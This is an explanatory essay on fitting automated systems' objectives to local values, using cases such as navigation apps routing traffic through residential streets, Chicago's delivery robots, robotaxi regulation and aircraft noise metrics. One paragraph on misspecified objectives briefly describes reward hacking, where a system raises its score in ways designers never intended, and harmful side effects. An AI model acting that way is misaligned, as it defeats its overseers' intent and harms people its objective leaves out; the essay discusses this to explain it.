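# Setting a machine's objective to fit local values when efficiency conflicts with them

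## How an efficient system comes to be rejected

Objective specification means stating what an automated system should pursue. Software now picks routes for drivers, sets the pace of warehouse work and decides which household a public service reaches first. It scores the possible plans and picks the one with the best score. Designers mostly score plans by speed, cost or throughput, which are easy to measure and affect the operator's costs. People who live beside the road or work in the warehouse may care more about quiet, rest, fairness or predictable schedules. They can therefore reject a system that does exactly what its designers specified.

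### Objectives, weights and limits

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build a system to maximize or minimize. The simplest kind of route planner minimizes minutes of driving. Suppose a woman driving home late at night has three possible routes. The motorway is slowest and passes no bedrooms. The main road is a little quicker and passes some. A residential street is quicker still, by a couple of minutes, and passes the windows of forty households. A planner that counts only minutes picks the residential street for her and for everyone behind her.

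Perhaps nobody at the company decided that forty households' sleep is worth nothing, but the planner behaves as if somebody had. A *weight* is the rate at which an objective exchanges one value for another, such as minutes of driving per household woken, and a planner that leaves noise out gives noise a weight of zero. Leaving a value out is therefore a judgement about what it is worth. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) note in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that the weights and the choice of which factors to include embed values in a system, and that some person or organisation has to make those choices. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) observe in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that the formula looks the same whether an omission was careless or deliberate, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell which.

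A *limit*, by contrast, is a condition every acceptable plan must meet, even if meeting it worsens the result on the objective, such as no through traffic on this street after ten at night. Limits are attractive because they are firm, but they don't reward the system for doing better than the minimum. If the town allows a hundred cars an hour and the shortcut still saves time, a planner that minimises only travel time will tend to send a hundred. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a new tower and, to maximise profit, includes the fewest the rule permits.

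A fourth route for the drive home might be slower than the main road and pass more houses. If time and noise are all that matter, nobody has a reason to take it. The three remaining routes make up the *trade-off curve*, the set of plans in which improving one value means worsening another (economists call it the Pareto frontier). Engineers can find this curve and use it to rule out plans that are bad for everyone, but it doesn't determine which of the three routes to take. That depends on a weight or a limit, which somebody has to choose.

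This is why calling a plan "optimal" does little to show that it is good. Laufer and colleagues point out that if a designer swaps "minimise" for "maximise" in the same problem, the worst plan becomes the optimal one. Abandoning efficiency to pursue only the neglected value doesn't help either, because, as they note, a carmaker that put safety above everything else would sell cars that stay parked.

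Real planners are less crude than the one in the example, but perhaps only slightly. Most route guidance seeks the least travel time, according to *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021), and this can mean leaving the highway for local streets to save a few minutes. A Google product manager quoted in TimesLIVE's *Ever wondered how Google Maps predicts traffic on your route?* (2020) also lists road quality, size and directness as factors. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) collected several services' descriptions of their own routing, but found none for Google Maps. One TomTom setting balances time against fuel and another balances time against distance, all of which the driver wants to keep low. None of the descriptions mentions noise.

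The operator can change any of this when it wants to. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month test in ten American cities in which Google raised the "perceived cost" of roughly 100 congested road segments per city, so that its planner favoured other roads of a similar type with similar travel times. The change altered under 2% of trips, and speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%. The results cover speeds, travel times, fuel and emissions, and the paper concludes that all road users gain. That conclusion does not address how the change affected people who live along the roads that took the extra cars.

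### Four causes of rejection

The first cause is that designers left a value out. In Piscataway, New Jersey, officials say apps divert drivers bound for a nearby interstate through a residential neighbourhood to save them a few minutes at rush hour. In CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood*, one resident says a neighbour waited over 20 minutes to get out of her driveway. The apps' objective covers only the travel time of the driver who asked for a route, so it leaves out her wait. She is one of the *affected people*, meaning everyone who bears a system's effects, whether or not they use it or pay for it.

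An omission from a system's objective becomes visible when people complain about one thing and the operator answers about another. In Consumerist's *Motorists Love Waze; People Who Live On Side Streets Not So Much* (2016), a resident described loud music, motors and pollution from 7:30 until 10 each morning. Waze, the navigation app that Google owns, replied that it alternates routes to avoid creating congestion of its own, and that sending large numbers of drivers down a residential street would not be effective. That may well be true, but it protects the street only once traffic starts to delay Waze's drivers, and a street gets noisy long before then. Similarly, delivery time doesn't measure the noise of a drone over Richardson, Texas.

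The remedy is to measure what the route planner's objective leaves out and add it. The mayor of Southern Shores, a beach town in North Carolina, says in The Drive's *Communities Are Telling Waze To Stop Sending Traffic Through Them* that Waze agreed to keep drivers off local streets once the town adopted a resolution. France has tried to do this nationally. Under a decree of August 2022, described in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*, local authorities can mark secondary roads as unfit for diverted traffic in a public database that any app can consult. Towns without such options cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h to increase travel time, the one quantity the planner does count, so that the street stops being a shortcut.

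Measuring comes first, and a value can drop out even there. California's AB 2015, which the governor signed in September 2026, orders a pilot study of how navigation apps affect local roads. El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps* lists four subjects for it: displaced congestion, wear on pavement, safety and emergency response times. Noise is not on the list. (Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2026) describes the law as stopping apps from routing cut-through traffic onto slow streets, but El Comercio's more detailed account says that it requires no immediate change to any route.)

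A town should also measure its traffic before blaming a navigation app. Los Angeles's transport department told WFAE (2016) that it could not name any one reason for the rise in cut-through traffic. When Cornacchia and colleagues simulated wider use of navigation services in Florence, Milan and Rome, traffic moved towards highways and main arteries, nearly the opposite of what residents report. But their simulation used typical traffic, with no accidents or roadworks, and could not include Waze. Residents may therefore be right about days with disruptions, even if the simulation is accurate for ordinary ones.

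A second kind of rejection comes from people who agree that the system counts the right things but dispute how much weight it gives each one. The mayor of Tremuson, a Breton town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway, told AlgorithmWatch that navigation apps are "a bit too fast at pushing drivers towards secondary roads". He had seen them do it when the main road was hardly congested. He thinks the time saved is too small to justify the detour, but he isn't asking for a ban.

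Outsiders can't easily tell whether a route planner gives little weight to sparing small roads or none at all, because the companies publish little about their formulas. If the planner sometimes picks a slower route to spare a small road, it gives this some weight, and the argument is over how much. More measurement won't settle that argument, because both sides may already agree on the traffic and travel times. Someone has to find out what trade-offs the affected people would accept, and these may differ between Tremuson and Paris.

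An efficient system can also be rejected because of *concentration*, when a burden falls on a few people even though the total or average is low. In simulations of heavy traffic in Milan by Cornacchia and colleagues, carbon dioxide emissions were 19–22% lower when every driver followed Google Maps or one of the TomTom services than when nobody did. But the share of emissions on highways and main arteries, about 6% of the network, rose from 10% to 26%, so emissions on those roads roughly doubled despite the lower total. Carbon dioxide does no special harm to people living beside the road, but they hear the engines that emit it.

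Concentration has a recognisable pattern. The operator's average is accurate, and the complaints come from the same few addresses week after week. In Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*, residents of one dead-end street count up to 50 empty robotaxis in an hour, a trifle for a city and a great deal for a cul-de-sac. (Waymo apologised and said it had fixed the routing; it has not explained the cause, which may have been a plain error.)

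Giving noise a bigger weight can concentrate traffic even more. A planner that minimises the number of households woken will send every car down the street with the fewest houses, every night. Limiting the burden on any one street or rotating among streets helps, but both shift part of the burden to new people. Piscataway's mayor is considering a ban on some left turns but hesitates because he does not want to move the problem into another neighbourhood.

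The last cause has little to do with the plan itself. People reject a system because the operator gave them no say or changed things too fast. Google's ten-city test added about 30 seconds on average to each rerouted driver's trip, according to *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, which adds that Google has not said whether it told the city governments beforehand. The measured loss to drivers was small, but Kristjan Port, in *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, focuses on the fact that drivers took longer routes without knowing it, and asks how much freedom people are ready to give up for a larger benefit. His unease is one commentator's and not evidence that drivers rejected the system, but it shows that this sort of objection can persist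 even when the results are good.

Adjusting the weights in a system's objective does not help when people object to having no say in it. Notice helps, as does a vote or an office that answers complaints. New Jersey officials have tried to reach the app companies on Piscataway's behalf without success. Sudden change is a separate grievance, because people arrange childcare and second jobs around the plan they have, and adopting even a better plan takes effort. Boston's school district withdrew a computer-made timetable in 2017 within weeks of announcing it.

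### What a place accepts and what is right

Many of these complaints appeal to a *local norm*, a standard of acceptable conduct or burden shared by people in a particular place or workplace. Examples are that heavy lorries stay out of the village centre and that nobody's shift changes without a week's notice. A norm differs from a set of individual preferences because people hold one another to it. Outsiders can break it without knowing it exists. Camille Combe, who co-wrote a report on urban congestion, told AlgorithmWatch that streets leading to schools and hospitals shouldn't attract heavy traffic, and that Waze's road classes don't distinguish them from other city streets.

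People don't always accept what is right or reject what is wrong. They may put up with a harm because they don't know about it, like the people Laufer and colleagues mention who live downstream of a factory and don't know that it pollutes the river. They may also refuse a burden that is fairly theirs. Residents with friends at city hall can push their street's traffic onto a street where nobody has such friends. WFAE reported that some residents have sent Waze false reports of crashes to keep drivers away. A few American cities have banned non-residents' traffic altogether. The drivers are on public roads and doing nothing illegal.

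A local norm is good evidence of what people value and will tolerate, and a designer who ignores it will probably fail. But the norm doesn't prove that the burden is just, so some limits should hold whatever the neighbours prefer. Horvitz and colleagues recommend writing down in advance the outcomes that no setting of the weights may produce.

### Where the problem was recognised

The problem first arose in operations research, the mathematics of planning. The field's main tool, linear programming, became prominent in the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Laufer and colleagues recount that planners used it for tasks as different as wood production and the allocation of air forces. The basic method takes a single objective, but peacetime decisions seldom have just one. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, presents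 formal ways of combining several.

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed from the 1990s, starts with the people affected. It asks designers to look for the values at stake from the outset and to consider "indirect stakeholders", people whom a technology affects though they never use it, which would include Piscataway's residents.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. Researchers now call this the problem of misspecified objectives, and Horvitz and colleagues list two of its results among the known failures of AI systems: reward hacking, where a system raises its score in a way its designers never intended, and side effects, where it damages something the objective doesn't mention. A gap in the objective matters more as the system gets better at its task. In January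 2015, the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* reported that apps were steering more and more cars through Sherman Oaks, whose steep, zig-zagging side streets even veteran drivers found daunting. The risk of getting lost had helped control traffic, so towns had never needed to write down a limit.

### The order of the work

Fitting an objective to a place starts with deciding whose values count and over what area, because a plan that suits a city may be ruinous for one street in it. Someone then measures what is at stake, such as noise at a bedroom window or tiredness at the end of a shift, in units the system can use. The next step is *elicitation*, which means finding out what people value and what they would give up for it, either by asking them or by watching what they choose. Designers express the answers as weights, limits or an order of priority, and work out which plans lie on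 the trade-off curve. The affected people, or someone who answers to them, choose one of those plans. The operator runs it, compares the result with what people were promised, and corrects it. Often that means returning to the first step, because the first people to complain tend to be those who were left out of it.

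## Deciding whose values count, and over what area

Before anyone measures noise or asks about trade-offs, someone has to decide which people count and how far away they may live. Either choice can reverse the result.

Suppose the residential street that saves a driver a couple of minutes has forty households, and each would pay a dollar a night to be rid of the traffic. Suppose also that 300 drivers each value the time saved at fifty cents. If only the street counts, the shortcut costs $40 a night and has no benefit. If the whole city counts, the same valuations give a net benefit of $110 a night, because the drivers' $150 is included.

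In practice, whoever runs the project tends to decide whose values count. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, analysed 56 publications about projects that involved the public in designing AI systems, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners who wrote them. The project's owners often, if not always, decided who was a stakeholder, what role each one had and whether they had to agree at the end. Sometimes a legislature had already limited the choices. Where it required an agency to use a risk-assessment tool, the people the agency consulted could discuss how to use the tool but not whether to use it.

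Consulting every affected person is hardly practical. Delgado and colleagues cite the criticism that value sensitive design becomes unmanageably large because it includes indirect stakeholders. Many projects therefore use stand-ins. One asked teachers to think like children while helping to design children's software.

### Four groups on one sidewalk

Chicago's delivery robots are a good case because the people with a stake in them want very different things. The City Council approved a trial in 2022. Coco Robotics began deliveries in late 2024 and Serve Robotics in September 2025, and by February 2026 each had about 50 robots carrying mostly restaurant meals. At the outset, the city's transport commissioner said she wanted to know whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users" (City of Chicago, 2022).

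Customers have the least reason to object to the delivery robots. According to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026), they can choose a robot or a person when they order, and can opt out of robots altogether. If only customers' values counted, the robots could go anywhere people order food.

Workers are divided over the robots. A dispatcher at Cut Cats, a courier firm run by cyclists, told WBEZ Chicago that the robots had not harmed the firm so far, but that he could see trouble once the delivery apps had their own. Serve argues on its website that robots free couriers for higher-value deliveries and create jobs in maintenance and remote assistance. Restaurant staff have a different problem. Employees at one restaurant, which does about 80% of its business in takeout and delivery, told CBS News (*Chicago delivery robot pilot program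 expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*) that the delivery services decide whether a robot or a driver turns up.

The robots also affect bystanders who never ordered anything. Ainsley Harris of Lincoln Park thought the first ones were "kind of cute", but she soured on them as their numbers grew, because she walks the same narrow sidewalks with a stroller, a labradoodle and a young child on a bike. Josh Robertson, a neighbour who started a petition to pause the trial, says he has received around 850 reports of collisions, injuries and blocked sidewalks. People submitted these through a form on the petition, so they help identify problems but are almost no use for estimating how often those problems occur.

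The last group is members of the public who benefit without taking part, such as residents of streets that get fewer delivery cars. They are unlikely to notice the benefit, and even less likely to attend a meeting about it. Serve's Chicago fleet manager made their case in WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026), arguing that if residents turn away the robot, the food will come by car or truck. Whether he is right depends on how many robot deliveries would otherwise have gone by car, since a robot that replaces a Cut Cats cyclist takes no car off the road.

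### The 1st Ward survey

Both companies wanted to cover all of the 1st Ward, which includes parts of West Town, Wicker Park and Logan Square. Its alderman (City Council member), Daniel La Spata, consulted residents first, through a virtual meeting with both companies on 2 February 2026 and an online survey. Futurism, citing the local news site Block Club Chicago, reported roughly 500 responses, with nearly 83% strongly against expansion. La Spata (2026), in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, put the figure at 83.7% of respondents from the ward. CBS News reported more than 750 responses, so the count of 500 was probably an early tally.

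La Spata let Coco stay in the small area it already served, east of Wood Street, but told both companies they could not expand. He accepted that deliveries add to congestion and said the city should look for other small vehicles to carry them. Coco said it would keep to its current area.

The percentage describes only the people who answered. They chose to take part, and they were around 1% of the ward, since a Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents. Suppose that only a fifth of residents, 11,000 people, strongly object to the robots, and that 4% of them fill in the survey, compared with 0.2% of the other 44,000. The alderman then receives 440 strong objections and 88 other replies, and announces that 83% are strongly opposed. He would announce the same figure if 83% of the ward really were strongly opposed and everyone was equally likely to reply. He couldn't tell from the survey which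 was the case, and more replies from the same sorts of people wouldn't help.

People with strong feelings seem to have been more likely to reply. According to CBS News, opposition rose to 91% when responses from outside the ward were included, and a person who fills in another ward's survey presumably cares strongly about robots. The same story ran under a headline about Lakeview East, which is not in the 1st Ward, so one area's result was used to represent another's opinion. Open surveys also tend to draw more responses from some districts than others. When the Chicago Department of Transportation invited comments on transport in the winter of 2024–25, it received 1,457 responses, with the largest numbers coming from the North Side, the lakefront and the Near West Side. In Boston, some groups of families answered a survey on school start times at much higher rates than others.

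La Spata's survey showed that at least 400 of his constituents objected strongly, for reasons that included safety and accessibility, and that any support in the ward was too mild to produce many replies. This gives a politician decent evidence about whether anyone is asking for more robots, but poor evidence of what the ward as a whole would accept. It also can't show whether the objectors would tolerate robots that kept to wide sidewalks, or that each replaced a car.

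A random sample of addresses, with reminders to people who don't reply, would come closer. Researchers can also question people where they meet the machines. For *Robots Among Us* (2022), a study in San José, students watched delivery robots for twelve hours downtown and at a shopping mall, keeping their distance to avoid influencing passers-by. They logged close calls and attempts to block or move the robots, and stopped people to ask them questions. This method reaches residents who never open an alderman's newsletter, but it misses anyone who has started to avoid the sidewalks the robots use.

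Serve's head of government affairs told Block Club that a robot is an option for the consumer and "not a mandate". That is true for customers, but Harris, pushing a stroller, cannot opt out. The companies' argument about cars is much better. Coco says its robots, which travel at up to about 5 mph, replace short car trips, cut delivery costs for restaurants and help them through busy mealtimes. If most of those trips would otherwise have been by car, the 1st Ward has protected its sidewalks by accepting more traffic and exhaust.

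There is little public evidence on this point. Both companies send the city monthly reports, but in March Robertson was still asking the city to release data on safety and accessibility. In The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, La Spata doubted that anyone was keeping an accurate account of costs and benefits. He was speaking after a Serve robot and a Coco robot had each broken a shelter within seven days, neither in his ward. Coco called its crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries.

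Complaints have continued elsewhere. In September 2026, a video of Coco robots bunched together on a sidewalk spread widely, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*. But the robots have been welcomed on the South Side, where neither company operated when La Spata held his survey. In June, Serve and the 6th Ward's alderman, Will Hall, invited residents to meet the robots over free meals from local restaurants, and nearly 100 people came. Hall says in Serve Robotics' *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward* that new technology has too often skipped the South Side, and that this pilot comes "on our terms". The service has since reached three neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*.

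People who attend a free lunch are an even less representative sample than people who answer an online survey, and the account of the lunch comes from the company. But Hall raised the concern that a district can be harmed by being left out, which nobody in the 1st Ward had reason to mention. The trial ends in May 2027 unless the City Council extends it. The council will then have to decide whether wards that want different things can have different rules.

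### Who has the authority to set the terms

La Spata's survey mattered because the companies were waiting for his approval. In Glendale, California, the city council decided for the whole city. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported that the council voted 3–2 to suspend the robots until officials knew more about who ran them and how they affected residents and restaurants. Other cities may know what their residents want but lack the power to require it.

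San Diego is in that position with driverless taxis. The state's utilities commission approved service there by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, over a formal protest from the city's transit agency. Waymo launched in September 2026, and the city council passed a resolution the same month. According to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, the resolution calls on the legislature and the governor to give cities more control, urges the companies to keep out of bike lanes and pedestrian paths, and asks the airport authority to ban the cars from the airport. The council had no power to order any of these measures. Councilmember Marni von Wilpert complained that local officials never had a chance to shape the policies or to say whether the cars should come at all. Waymo called the resolution premature and pointed out that it had trained nearly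 300 local first responders.

Under Pennsylvania law, only the state transportation department, PennDOT, may regulate self-driving vehicles. When Philadelphia's council held a hearing in May 2026, Waymo sent written testimony but no witnesses. Its spokesman told PhillyVoice (2026) that reopening the decision in the council "ignores the law". Councilmember Jim Harrity said, "These things are driving on our streets and we have no say." If PennDOT certifies driverless service in the city, Waymo need only notify the local government ten days before it starts.

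There is a reasonable case for deciding at state level. Cars cross city boundaries many times a day, and a company that had to meet a different safety standard in each suburb might serve none of them. A state can also afford to employ people who understand the technology. But PhillyVoice notes that PennDOT, the state regulator, doesn't handle safety or law enforcement on Philadelphia's local roads, so someone else will have to deal with a robotaxi in front of an ambulance. PennDOT also doesn't answer specifically to the city's roughly 60,000 gig workers, many of whom drive for a living.

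The arguments for state control are strongest for rules about the vehicle itself, such as how well it brakes or how it detects a child, and weak for rules about where forty empty cars wait at two in the morning. A legislature could let cities decide where empty cars wait without creating a patchwork of safety standards. Even without such a law, a city may have some power over the land a fleet uses. Santa Monica's dispute with Waymo over noise from the company's charging lots is based on that power.

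### How much moral judgements differ between places

Who decides would matter less if people everywhere wanted roughly the same things. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, reports the largest attempt to find out whether they do. Visitors to a website called the Moral Machine judged what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma had two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing one group or swerving and killing another. The software randomly varied the potential victims' number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. With enough answers, the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would spare someone.

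"The Moral Machine Experiment" collected about 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. Respondents across the world strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Grouping the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin America, together with France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality also gave more weight to a victim's social status.

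For the strongest preferences, the clusters agree on the direction and differ in degree, so their objectives could list the same values with different weights. If that is also true of quiet and rest, a designer could use one list of values in many places and ask people in each place only for the weights. The experiment offers no direct evidence that it is, because it covered only choices about who should die.

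There are good reasons not to base policy on these results. The respondents selected themselves, just as they did in the 1st Ward, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Forty million decisions make the estimates precise for such people but do little to make them representative of a country. The format also forced respondents to choose between potential victims. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that when people could also choose to treat the potential victims equally, most wanted the car to ignore sex, age and status. So some of the preferences may result from the questionnaire's lack of that option.

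Real cars seldom have to choose between two certain deaths. They constantly make small adjustments, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, that shift slight risks from one person to another. Even a perfect survey of people's preferences wouldn't show whether those preferences are defensible. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that in an unavoidable accident a car must not distinguish between people by age or sex, whatever the public thinks. Awad and his colleagues argued that officials who depart from public opinion should know that they are doing so and be ready to explain why, which seems right. They didn't claim that governments should obey the majority.

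The country is too large a unit for local decisions. Even within one city, the aldermen of the 1st and 6th Wards gave opposite answers about the same robot.

### When the local norm is wrong

The main objection to fitting a system to local values is that local values can be bad. In the first half of the twentieth century, white homeowners in much of Chicago signed covenants not to sell or rent to Black families. An objective that faithfully reflected that local norm would have helped enforce segregation. A milder objection is that following local values can deny benefits to people elsewhere. If every district may refuse its share of traffic, charging lots or delivery robots, the city as a whole can end up worse off even when each refusal is reasonable.

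A moral relativist denies that there is a neutral standpoint from which to judge the norm. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that judgements of right and wrong make sense only in relation to an agreement among some group of people. On this view, if the 1st Ward's residents share an understanding that machines don't belong on sidewalks, an engineer in Los Angeles has no standpoint from which to call them mistaken. But this leaves open who is party to the agreement. The families shut out by the covenants, for example, were not party to the agreement among the homeowners who signed them. A relativist can answer that both groups belonged to a larger community with its own agreement, but must then say how large that community is, which is the question relativism was supposed to settle. Relativism also doesn't imply that outsiders should leave a community alone. As Bernard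 Williams pointed out, "never interfere with another society's morality" is itself a universal rule.

Pluralists, of whom Isaiah Berlin is the best known, think that there are several real values and no common scale that ranks them. Quiet is good and so is a cheap hot dinner, and two communities can balance them differently without either being wrong. This fits the two wards well. Pluralists can also condemn the covenants, because Berlin thought the range of genuine human values was limited, and a wish to keep out neighbours because of their race falls outside it. But pluralism doesn't provide a method for deciding, in a hard case, whether a value falls within that range.

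Universalists hold that one standard applies to everyone. A utilitarian, for instance, counts each person's interests equally wherever they live. The same standard will justify different rules in different places, with fewer robots where sidewalks are narrow and more where shops are far away, so a universalist might well approve of both aldermen's decisions. Universalists also have the least trouble accounting for outsiders, whose interests count in full from the start. The difficulty is in applying the standard, because officials who claim to act for everyone can be ignorant of a place or too close to a company. Harrity would probably not accept PennDOT as a neutral judge of Philadelphia's interests.

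A common proposal draws on each view by having rights set a floor and letting local people choose freely above it. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a right works like a trump card, defeating ordinary arguments from the general good. American law already provides part of such a floor. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a ward can't vote to let robots block the only route a wheelchair user has, however many residents like the service. Under this proposal, a designer would write rights as limits and let residents set the weights.

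Deciding what goes into the floor is difficult. Few people would leave out racial equality or physical safety, but it is less clear whether a night's sleep should count as a right. A long list would leave a neighbourhood little to decide, while a short one that rules out only serious injury and exclusion would still permit a good deal of misery.

A floor also does little about benefits to people elsewhere, since a stranger's slightly faster delivery isn't a right. Those cases depend more on who bears the effects of a refusal. When the 1st Ward turned the robots away, many of the people who lost the service were its own residents, as are many of those who will live with the extra cars. That makes its veto fairly easy to defend, even on weak survey evidence. A ward that closed its streets to ambulances on their way to the next ward would be harder to defend, because it would endanger other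 people for the sake of its own quiet. Most disputes fall between these two, like the left-turn bans in Piscataway that might push traffic into another neighbourhood. The people in that neighbourhood should have a say before the ban takes effect.

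## Putting noise into the objective

A planner can weigh time against noise only if noise has a numerical measure. For aircraft, regulators mostly use a daily average of sound energy, which is easy to compute. Surveys find more annoyed people where this average is higher, but it doesn't show how often the noise occurs, which is a large part of what people under a flight path complain about.

### From one flight to a daily average

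The *decibel* (dB) measures sound on a logarithmic scale. A rise of three decibels means about double the energy. A rise of ten means ten times the energy, but people hear it as only roughly twice as loud.

The noise of a passing aircraft rises and then fades, so a single reading doesn't describe it. *Sound exposure level* is the steady level that would deliver the sound energy of the whole event in one second. A drone heard at a steady 60 dB for ten seconds has a sound exposure level of 70 dB, because delivering ten seconds of sound energy in one second makes the sound ten times as intense.

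The *day-night average level* adds up the energy of every event in 24 hours and spreads it evenly over the day. Before adding, it raises any sound between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. by 10 dB, so one flight at night counts as ten in the daytime. For identical flights the formula is:

day-night average level = sound exposure level + 10 log₁₀(D + 10N) − 49.4

D is the number of daytime flights and N the number at night. The constant 49.4 is 10 log₁₀(86,400), where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

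Suppose 100 drones pass over a house between breakfast and dinner, so the people inside hear one about every eight minutes. If each flight has a sound exposure level of 70 dB, the day-night average level is 70 + 20 − 49.4, or 40.6 dB, about as loud as a quiet library. American aviation policy treats noise as significant at 65 dB. Reaching that level would take about 27,500 such flights a day, or one every two seconds from seven in the morning until ten at night.

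A single flight with a sound exposure level of 90 dB also gives 40.6 dB. The formula gives the same result for one loud bang as for 100 hums, though hardly anyone would find them alike. One remedy is to report a count alongside the average. Australian officials began promoting counts of flights louder than 70 dB around 2000, after residents near Sydney's third runway found that the average had given them little idea of what to expect.

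The average also doesn't reflect what the noise sounds like. In 2017 Andrew Christian and Randolph Cabell of NASA played people recordings of small drones and road vehicles and asked how annoying each was. People found the drones about as annoying as road vehicles with sound exposure levels 5 or 6 dB higher. *Autonomous Aerial Delivery Vehicles, a Survey of Techniques* (2021) attributes the annoyance to pure tones and high-frequency sound from the propellers, and adds that larger drones annoy people more.

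A designer could correct for this by adding 5 or 6 dB to every drone's noise level, which is like counting each drone as three or four vans. But the correction comes from people rating short recordings in a laboratory. It may not hold for someone in her garden hearing her fortieth drone of the day, or for drones much heavier than those recorded.

### How many people a given level annoys

To put noise into an objective, a designer needs to know how people are affected at each decibel level. The standard tool is a curve that shows the share of residents who are "highly annoyed" at each level. The acoustician Theodore Schultz drew the first widely used one in 1978 by combining earlier surveys about aircraft, road and rail noise. American policy still relies on his curve, although its evidence dates from the 1970s and the last thorough review was in 1992.

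The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, has since run a much larger survey, the *Neighborhood Environmental Survey*. Over the year from October 2015, more than 10,000 people near 20 airports answered a postal questionnaire about how much each of 13 things bothered them at home, including litter, crime and a lack of parks. Aircraft noise was fifth on the list, so people didn't know the survey was about aircraft. That makes it much harder for the angriest residents to dominate the results than in the 1st Ward's survey on delivery robots. Those residents could still have been somewhat more likely to reply, since the response rate was 40%, according to the survey's technical report (Miller, 2021).

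The survey counted people as highly annoyed if they chose one of the top two ratings out of five. At 65 dB, between 60.1% and 70.9% of people were highly annoyed, compared with 12.3% on the 1992 version of Schultz's curve, according to the law firm Kaplan Kirsch (2021). At 60 dB, the share was between 43.8% and 53.7%, compared with 6.5% on the curve. At 50 dB, it was about 20%, according to slides from the Sherman Oaks Neighborhood Council in Los Angeles.

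It isn't clear why the two curves are so far apart. Airports now handle more flights by quieter aircraft, which can leave the average noise level unchanged while the number of interruptions rises. People may also have become less tolerant, or may answer a postal survey differently from the older surveys. In follow-up calls with about 2,000 of the respondents, most of those likely to be annoyed said that aircraft had startled, frightened or woken them at home. That fits the theory that single events matter more than the average, but the FAA warns that the results of the calls are statistically weaker than those of the postal survey.

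The FAA said in *Neighborhood Environmental Survey Frequently Asked Questions* that it was not proposing any immediate change of policy. Its threshold remains 65 dB, though according to its own evidence about two-thirds of the people living at that level are highly annoyed.

A national curve also hides how much places differ. Sanford Fidell and colleagues (2011), in *A First-Principles Model for Estimating the Prevalence of Annoyance with Aircraft Noise Exposure*, worked out for each of several dozen communities the level at which half the residents would be highly annoyed. The average was about 73 dB, and the standard deviation about 7 dB. A community one standard deviation more tolerant than average would therefore put up with about 25 times as many identical flights as one that was equally far on the other side. (In the FAA's survey, half were highly annoyed at only about 60 dB.)

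Differences that large are a problem for anyone copying a noise weight from one city to another. Some of the variation is probably measurement error, and some must come from things a microphone can't pick up, such as whether people trust the airport or had any warning. Even so, a designer who uses the national curve to predict how many flights one suburb will accept could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

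### The Phoenix flight paths

In the 2010s the FAA began replacing flight routes based on ground beacons with routes based on satellites. Aircraft on the old routes spread across a wide band. Satellite guidance keeps them much closer to a single line, which can be shorter and is easier to manage, but the people beneath that line hear almost every flight.

Phoenix got its new flight routes on 18 September 2014. Judge Griffith (2017) recounted the history in *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Michael Huerta, et al*, his opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. For decades the FAA had sent aircraft over industrial and agricultural land. The city had planned its zoning around those routes and spent hundreds of millions of dollars buying or soundproofing the worst-affected homes. One new route increased air traffic over historic neighbourhoods and parks by 300%. The added traffic was mostly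 jets, where only propeller aircraft had flown before.

The FAA's noise modelling had predicted that two areas would get an increase large enough to be "potentially controversial" but too small to count as significant under its criteria. In Boston, Charlotte and elsewhere, the FAA had taken a rise of 5 dB or more in areas with average levels of 45–60 dB as a sign that a plan was likely to be highly controversial. In Phoenix it concluded the opposite from the same sort of rise and skipped further environmental review.

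Within two weeks the airport had received more noise complaints than in all of the previous year. Residents said the flights rattled their windows and kept them awake. An FAA regional administrator admitted to the city council that the agency's preparations were "probably not enough".

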